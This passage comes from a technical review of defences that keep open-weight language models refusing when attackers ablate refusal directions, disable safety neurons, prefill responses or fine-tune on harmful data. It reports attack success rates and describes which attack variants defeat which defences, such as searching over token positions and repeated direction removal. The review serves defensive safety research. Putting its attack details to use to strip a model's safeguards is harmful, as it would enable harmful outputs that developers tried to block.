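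On the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, harm averaged 0.504 and the lowest of the three behaviour measures was 0.949, giving a score of 0.496 × 0.949 × 1 = 0.47. With ReFAT, average harm rose to 0.696 and the score fell to 0.304 × 0.961 × 1 = 0.29.

Because the score multiplies the factors, a defence can't score well by ruining the model. LAT, for example, almost eliminated harm on Llama-3.2-1B but scored 0.09 because the model then refused more than 85% of benign prompts.

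The left half of the table below gives scores with harm averaged over the attacks. The right half uses only the most harmful attack on each model.

| Model | Undefended, average | ReFAT, average | ART, average | Undefended, worst | ReFAT, worst | ART, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
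| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Phi-4 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

When harm was averaged across attacks, ReFAT scored lower than the undefended version for five of the eight models, and ART did so for two. Under the worst attack, ReFAT and ART each scored lower than the undefended version only for OLMo-2-13B.

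The averages look bad for ReFAT because some of the weaker attacks barely affect certain undefended models. On Phi-4, removing a difference-in-means direction gave a harm rating of 0.10 without any defence and 0.82 after ReFAT. But the strongest attack, the automated search tool, reached 0.84 on the undefended model and 0.74 after ReFAT. An attacker with unlimited retries would use the strongest attack with or without ReFAT, so the right half of the table is the better guide to this threat. There, ReFAT shows only a small benefit, with an average of 0.23 compared with 0.17 for undefended models.

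The benchmark's basic attack also seems weak on some models. On the undefended Gemma-2-2B, its harm rating was 0.12, whereas Coalson and Hong's difference-in-means attack succeeded 91% of the time. The two measures differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. One likely reason is that the basic attack estimates the direction only at the last prompt token. When Brugere and colleagues tried each of the last five tokens on the undefended Llama-3.2-1B, harm ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.76.

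Letting the attacker also choose among the last five tokens undid most of ART's protection. On Llama-3.2-1B, three kinds of weight edit had produced harm ratings of at most 0.05 against ART. With the added choice, the highest rating was 0.54, compared with 0.80 on the undefended model.

Brugere and colleagues retrained every rival defence themselves. ReFAT and ART have no public code, so the researchers rebuilt both from their papers and chose their own training data for ReFAT. Coalson and Hong had already failed to reproduce ReFAT's results, so either the method is fragile or its paper leaves out something important. Poor settings alone don't seem to explain ReFAT's low scores, because Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of it on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best one they reported scored 0.40, below the undefended model's 0.50 in that experiment.

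ART's two low scores are weaker evidence. Its published learning rate was meant for training all the weights, and the researchers acknowledge that it is too low for the small adapters they trained instead. When they raised it on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, ART comfortably beat the undefended model. They left it unchanged on the other six models, including the two where ART scored below the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues also proposed ART as an addition to other defences, but the benchmark tested it alone.

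Results can vary a good deal between training runs with identical settings. Three runs of ART on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Coalson and Hong's bootstrap doesn't capture this variation.

Brugere and colleagues mention DeepRefusal in their survey of earlier work, but they tested neither it nor progressive alignment, so the benchmark's poor results for ReFAT don't show whether removing directions cumulatively works better. The benchmark also lacks an attack that optimizes a direction on the defended model, as RDO does, which is the kind of attack that exposed Llama3-8B's vulnerability. It does include an attack that removes several directions together. Running that attack on a progressively aligned model would provide a joint-removal test, which Coalson and Hong didn't report.

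### Harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples doesn't need to know how it refuses, because training adjusts whatever weights prevent a harmful answer. Removing directions, by contrast, requires finding the ones that matter for refusal.

Having more refusal mechanisms may therefore slow fine-tuning very little. Suppose a model has several mechanisms with strengths $c_i$, and its chance of refusing depends on their total:

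$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_i c_i$$

Training the model to comply lowers the loss $\log(1 + e^{z})$, whose derivative with respect to every $c_i$ is $P(\text{refuse})$. Each update therefore weakens all the mechanisms at once. With a step size of 0.1, a single mechanism of strength 5 takes about 60 updates to reach zero, and ten such mechanisms take about 51.

If the model instead refused according to its strongest mechanism alone, each update would weaken only that one, and ten mechanisms would take about ten times as many updates as one. That still wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2-7B-Chat with six small updates, and ten times as many is 60. Real mechanisms share weights and don't behave this neatly, so the calculation only shows why success against ablation may not carry over to fine-tuning.

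Experiments on other defences also show that resistance to weight edits does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned each defended version of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. Harm ratings ended between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model, and four of the seven defences did slightly worse than no defence. ART's rating was 0.76 after fine-tuning, although the strongest weight edit in the standard tests had produced a rating of only 0.05. Even Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, ended at 0.76.

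A defence against fine-tuning does not necessarily protect against weight edits that remove refusal. When Kuo and colleagues tried their full set of edits on Llama3.1-8B, SEAM reduced attack success on three sets of harmful requests only from 85% to 73%, from 97% to 96% and from 97% to 93%. They argue that pretrained models already hold much harmful knowledge, so an attacker often needs only to stop the model from refusing, not to teach it anything new.

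Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning attacks from their work on DeepRefusal, and Coalson and Hong report no fine-tuning test of progressive alignment. A useful test would fine-tune an original model and its progressively aligned version on the same harmful examples and measure attack success after every few updates. If both versions stopped refusing after a similar number of updates, the extra refusal mechanisms would offer no practical protection against this attack.

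## Other ways to make refusal harder to remove

Progressive alignment removes directions from a model's activations during training. A developer could instead change the refusals in the training data, the refusal direction an attacker can estimate, the neurons that refusal depends on, or what the model knows. Most of these methods look compatible with progressive alignment, but nobody appears to have tried a combination, so predictions about how they would work together are based on how each works alone.

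### Varying how refusals begin

Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that this repetition helps explain why refusal depends on so few directions. Training on a refusal that begins with token $r$ pushes the last layer's activation in the direction

$$w_r - Wp$$

where $w_r$ is the vector for that token in the model's output matrix $W$, and $Wp$ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions $p$. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets much the same push, whatever its subject.

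Labunets uses stable rank to measure how concentrated such changes are. If the rows of a matrix $M$ are the changes for different prompts, and $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values, then

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The numerator is the total squared length of the rows. The denominator is the most that any single direction contributes to that total.

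Suppose training shifts the activations for four harmful prompts by (3, 0) each. The squared lengths of the shifts sum to 36, one direction accounts for all of it, and the stable rank is 1. If training instead shifts two of them by (3, 0) and the other two by (0, 3), the sum is the same, but no direction accounts for more than 18, so the stable rank is 2. Ablating the direction of the average shift removes the shifts completely in the first case. In the second, the average shift is (1.5, 1.5), and ablating its direction turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), which is 71% as long.

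Stable rank can also be computed for the opening tokens, where it equals one divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. For example, the stable rank of 80 refusals is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 openings.

Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public checkpoints from several training stages. On sets of 60 harmful prompts, the differences between the model's activations and its average benign activation had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. In a middle layer, one small training step on the first token of a refusal moved activations roughly along the refusal direction, while a step on a harmful or random reply moved them the opposite way. This supports the claim that training on opening tokens shapes the refusal direction.

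The best evidence that varied openings help is a fine-tuning experiment in which Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions it normally answered. The training refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, depending on the run. Labunets compared the first checkpoint from each run that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals. The openings are the likely cause, because the questions were the same in every run.

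However, the experiment was far from a test of a finished safety-trained model, because it used one small model, harmless questions and checkpoints that still answered up to 40% of them. Labunets also left out attacks that remove several directions. In the example above, removing both axes would erase every shift, and each prompt relies on only one axis. Refusal can therefore use many directions across prompts even when no single prompt has a backup direction.

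Varied refusal openings would be easy to add to progressive alignment. The method trains on refusals that the model wrote itself, which probably begin alike, but a developer could ask the model to vary the openings and still have refusals in its own words. Coalson and Hong measure over-refusal by searching for stock phrases. That would have to change, because the search would miss unusual refusals and make the model look more helpful than it is.

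### Explaining the topic before refusing

A developer can also change the text of the whole refusal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason for it. The training data contained 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals written by GPT-4o, and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

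They then attacked each trained model by editing its weights. They estimated new refusal directions at every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The results on 550 harmful questions, in per cent, were:

| Model | Refusal after the edit, original model | Refusal after the edit, extended refusals | Coherent replies after the edit, extended refusals |
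|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

Before the edit, the models trained on extended refusals refused every question. The training lowered their MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

Abu Shairah and colleagues think that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. Labunets' account suggests the simpler explanation that this training also varies how refusals open, since a reply that starts by describing its topic has a different first word for nearly every prompt.

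The refusal rates may overstate how much refusal survived, because the judge only sorted replies into safe and unsafe. A model that has learned to start with a neutral overview might lose its refusal and give only the overview, which the judge would count as a refusal. Some of the improvement may also come from extra safety training of any kind, because the table compares the trained models with the originals, not with models trained to give short refusals to the same prompts.

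Progressive alignment could use extended refusals in place of ordinary ones. This might help with the method's worst weakness, prefilling on Llama3-8B, because the model would practise refusing after several sentences that aren't a refusal. But those sentences give a neutral overview rather than agree to help, so a developer would probably still need harmful openings in the training data. Extended refusals written by the model itself would also be better than GPT-4o's, given the side effects of training on another model's text.

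Later tokens matter even when a model starts by refusing. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. On 68 of them, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, but 52 of those 68 replies went on to give harmful content. Their defence trains the model on complete refusals throughout fine-tuning. It is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, and can't protect against someone who trains a downloaded copy.

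### Making harmful and benign activations overlap

Difference-in-means finds a refusal direction because harmful and benign prompts have different average activations. *INSEP* trains the model to reduce that difference relative to the spread of the activations. Let $\hat{r}$ be the difference-in-means direction at a layer and $p(x) = h(x)\cdot\hat{r}$ the component of a prompt's activation along it. For a set $U$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of benign ones, the separability is

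$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\text{Var}_U[p] + \text{Var}_S[p]}$$

Suppose activations along the direction average 7 for harmful prompts and 2 for benign ones, both with a variance of 1. The separability is 25/2 = 12.5. Moving the averages to 5 and 4 would lower it to 0.5. Halving every activation would leave it at 12.5, because the squared difference and the variances would all fall to a quarter. The model therefore can't lower the loss just by shrinking its activations.

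Lowering separability could easily destroy refusal, so the full loss also preserves the model's behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{R} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{C} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{P}$$

Here $d$ is the separability averaged over the chosen layers, and $d_0$ is its value before training. $\mathcal{R}$ trains the model to repeat its original refusals of harmful prompts, and $\mathcal{C}$ trains it to repeat its original answers to benign ones. $\mathcal{P}$ trains it to refuse after an agreeable opening. Training recomputes $\hat{r}$ for every small batch. It also picks the harmful and benign prompts that are currently easiest to separate, to focus on what an attacker could still exploit.

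INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models in its developers' benchmark. Training against prefilling gave it some advantage, since prefilling was one of the five attacks and none of the other methods had an equivalent term.

The trained model must still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, or it would have to treat them alike. Separability can be low along $\hat{r}$ and high along another direction. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 1 along an axis where each group has a variance of 100, and by 0.1 along an axis where each has a variance of 0.0001. The difference-in-means direction points almost entirely along the first axis, where the separability is only about 0.005, compared with 50 along the second.

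Refusal direction optimization could test whether removing such a hidden direction would disable refusal, because it searches for directions by their effects. Brugere and colleagues suggest reducing separability along several axes at once, but they have not tried it.

INSEP would interfere with progressive alignment if a developer trained both together, because each round's search starts from the difference-in-means direction, which INSEP makes uninformative. Running INSEP after the last round would avoid this. But INSEP's loss preserves only the model's ordinary behaviour, so it could weaken the backup refusal mechanisms while leaving normal refusals intact. A developer could guard against that by training on INSEP's loss plus progressive alignment's refusal loss, computed with all the earlier directions removed.

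### Aliases and decoys

Some defences edit the weights of a finished model so that an attacker estimates the wrong refusal direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) changes the matrices that write the refusal signal to write small random vectors, called aliases, instead. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read the signal so that later layers respond roughly as before.

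The adjustment is imperfect. On Llama3-8B, the method lowered scores by 0.35 points on MMLU and 1.4 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On Gemma2-9B, GSM8K fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, and a weight edit still removed much of the model's refusal, although less than before. When Brugere and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B with this defence in place, only 54% of replies were coherent. Truong points out that the aliases are also useless if an attacker can get the original weights, so a developer would have to add them before the first release.

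*Decoy Direction Optimization* leaves the real refusal signal in place and adds a larger false one. It repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that, when the refusal signal is strong, they write a decoy signal at right angles to it. If the real difference between harmful and benign prompts is 5 along one axis and the decoy adds 20 along a perpendicular axis, the estimated refusal direction lies 76 degrees from the real one, and removing it mostly removes the decoy.

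On Llama3-8B, this cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and each optimization run took about two minutes on one GPU. The protection was much weaker against an attacker who repeatedly estimated and removed a new direction, with the earlier ones still removed. The worst-case success rate of this attack was 65%, and it was 58% even against the best trained defence in the comparison.

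The same attack would be a useful test of progressive alignment. A success rate well below 58% under the same conditions would be good evidence that the method builds backup refusal mechanisms that other training doesn't.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) adds a false signal at the layer where the attacker is expected to measure, and cancels it at the next layer. On four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, this raised the average refusal rate from 16% to 72% against the strongest edits found by Heretic, an automated weight-editing tool. The defense is still weakest against attackers who estimate one direction for the whole model.

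A developer could add aliases or decoys after the last round of progressive alignment, because adding them earlier would mislead the developer when searching for refusal directions. An attacker who got past the decoys would still have to defeat the backup mechanisms. But a decoy that responds to only one refusal direction might not hide the others, so a progressively aligned model would probably need several decoys.

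### Training other neurons to take over

Safety can also depend heavily on a small share of a model's neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. The NeuroStrike attack finds such neurons and switches them off.

SafeNeuron, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, finds the safety neurons once and freezes them during further safety training, so that other neurons have to learn to support refusal. *NeuronGuard*, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), is closer to progressive alignment because it disables the neurons and keeps searching for new ones:

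1. Train a linear classifier at each layer to tell 750 harmful prompts from 750 benign ones.
2. Select the 5% of neurons at each layer whose weights most strongly indicate harm.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts both normally and with those neurons set to zero, while keeping its predictions similar in the two cases.
4. Repeat the search every 200 training steps.

NeuroStrike succeeded 81% to 89% of the time on three undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. SafeNeuron reduced this to between 21% and 28%, and NeuronGuard to between 2% and 4%. When Gao and colleagues replaced NeuronGuard's repeated search with SafeNeuron's single search on the Llama model, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 29%.

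This independently supports searching again as the weights change. Xie and colleagues found the opposite when they recomputed refusal directions for DeepRefusal. The findings may differ because NeuronGuard uses 1,500 prompts for each search and keeps the result for 200 steps, which probably makes its targets much steadier than the recomputed directions were.

Gao and colleagues also tested a repeated attack, in which they removed the safety neurons, searched the damaged model for new ones, removed those too, and continued. They report that NeuronGuard remained robust. They also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that an attacker can't exploit the neurons disabled in training and that each remaining safety neuron fails independently, which needs testing.

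NeuronGuard has some weaknesses that progressive alignment could help with. Each search replaces the previous set of disabled neurons, so the model could alternate between groups. If every earlier set stayed disabled, ten sets that didn't overlap would take out half of the neurons, whereas ten directions take up very little of the activation space. NeuronGuard also trains on one fixed refusal template, which by Labunets' account should concentrate refusal again. Its tests measured accuracy on four tasks, but not over-refusal.

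A bigger problem may be that its classifier finds neurons that indicate harm, which may not be the ones that turn recognition into refusal. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, attacks on the models succeeded at least 97% of the time. Yet new classifiers could separate harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly using the models' later layers. Backups for recognising harm would not have helped these models if the link between recognition and refusal had no backup.

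A developer could disable neurons and remove directions on the same harmful prompts, perhaps in alternate batches. Progressive alignment already made the safety neurons of most tested models harder to remove without damaging general ability, so combining the two methods might add little. It would help most if it forced the model to refuse through parts of the network that neither method reaches alone.

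### Removing dangerous knowledge

All these methods leave the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes refusal can still use it. Taking dangerous material out of the training data, or training the model to forget it, limits the harm such an attacker can do.

This matters particularly for fine-tuning attacks, because teaching a model a missing skill should take more data and expertise than teaching it to stop refusing. An attacker who already has the missing material could still put it in the prompt or train on it, so removal helps most when the material is hard to find.

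The effect can be partial, as recent experience with hacking skills shows. Before the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). According to Constantin (2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

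One probable reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Maier also notes that the new model shares its base with its predecessor and differs mainly in later training. Filtering the later data would not remove what the base model had already learned. Removal may work better for specialised knowledge that few legitimate tasks require, but it can't do much about harms that need little knowledge, such as writing threats.

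A developer could combine knowledge removal with progressive alignment by removing the knowledge first and training refusal afterwards. The two would need separate tests, because a judge might rate a useless answer as harmless even when the model tried to comply. Measuring refusals as well as attack success would show whether the model was still refusing or didn't know the answer.
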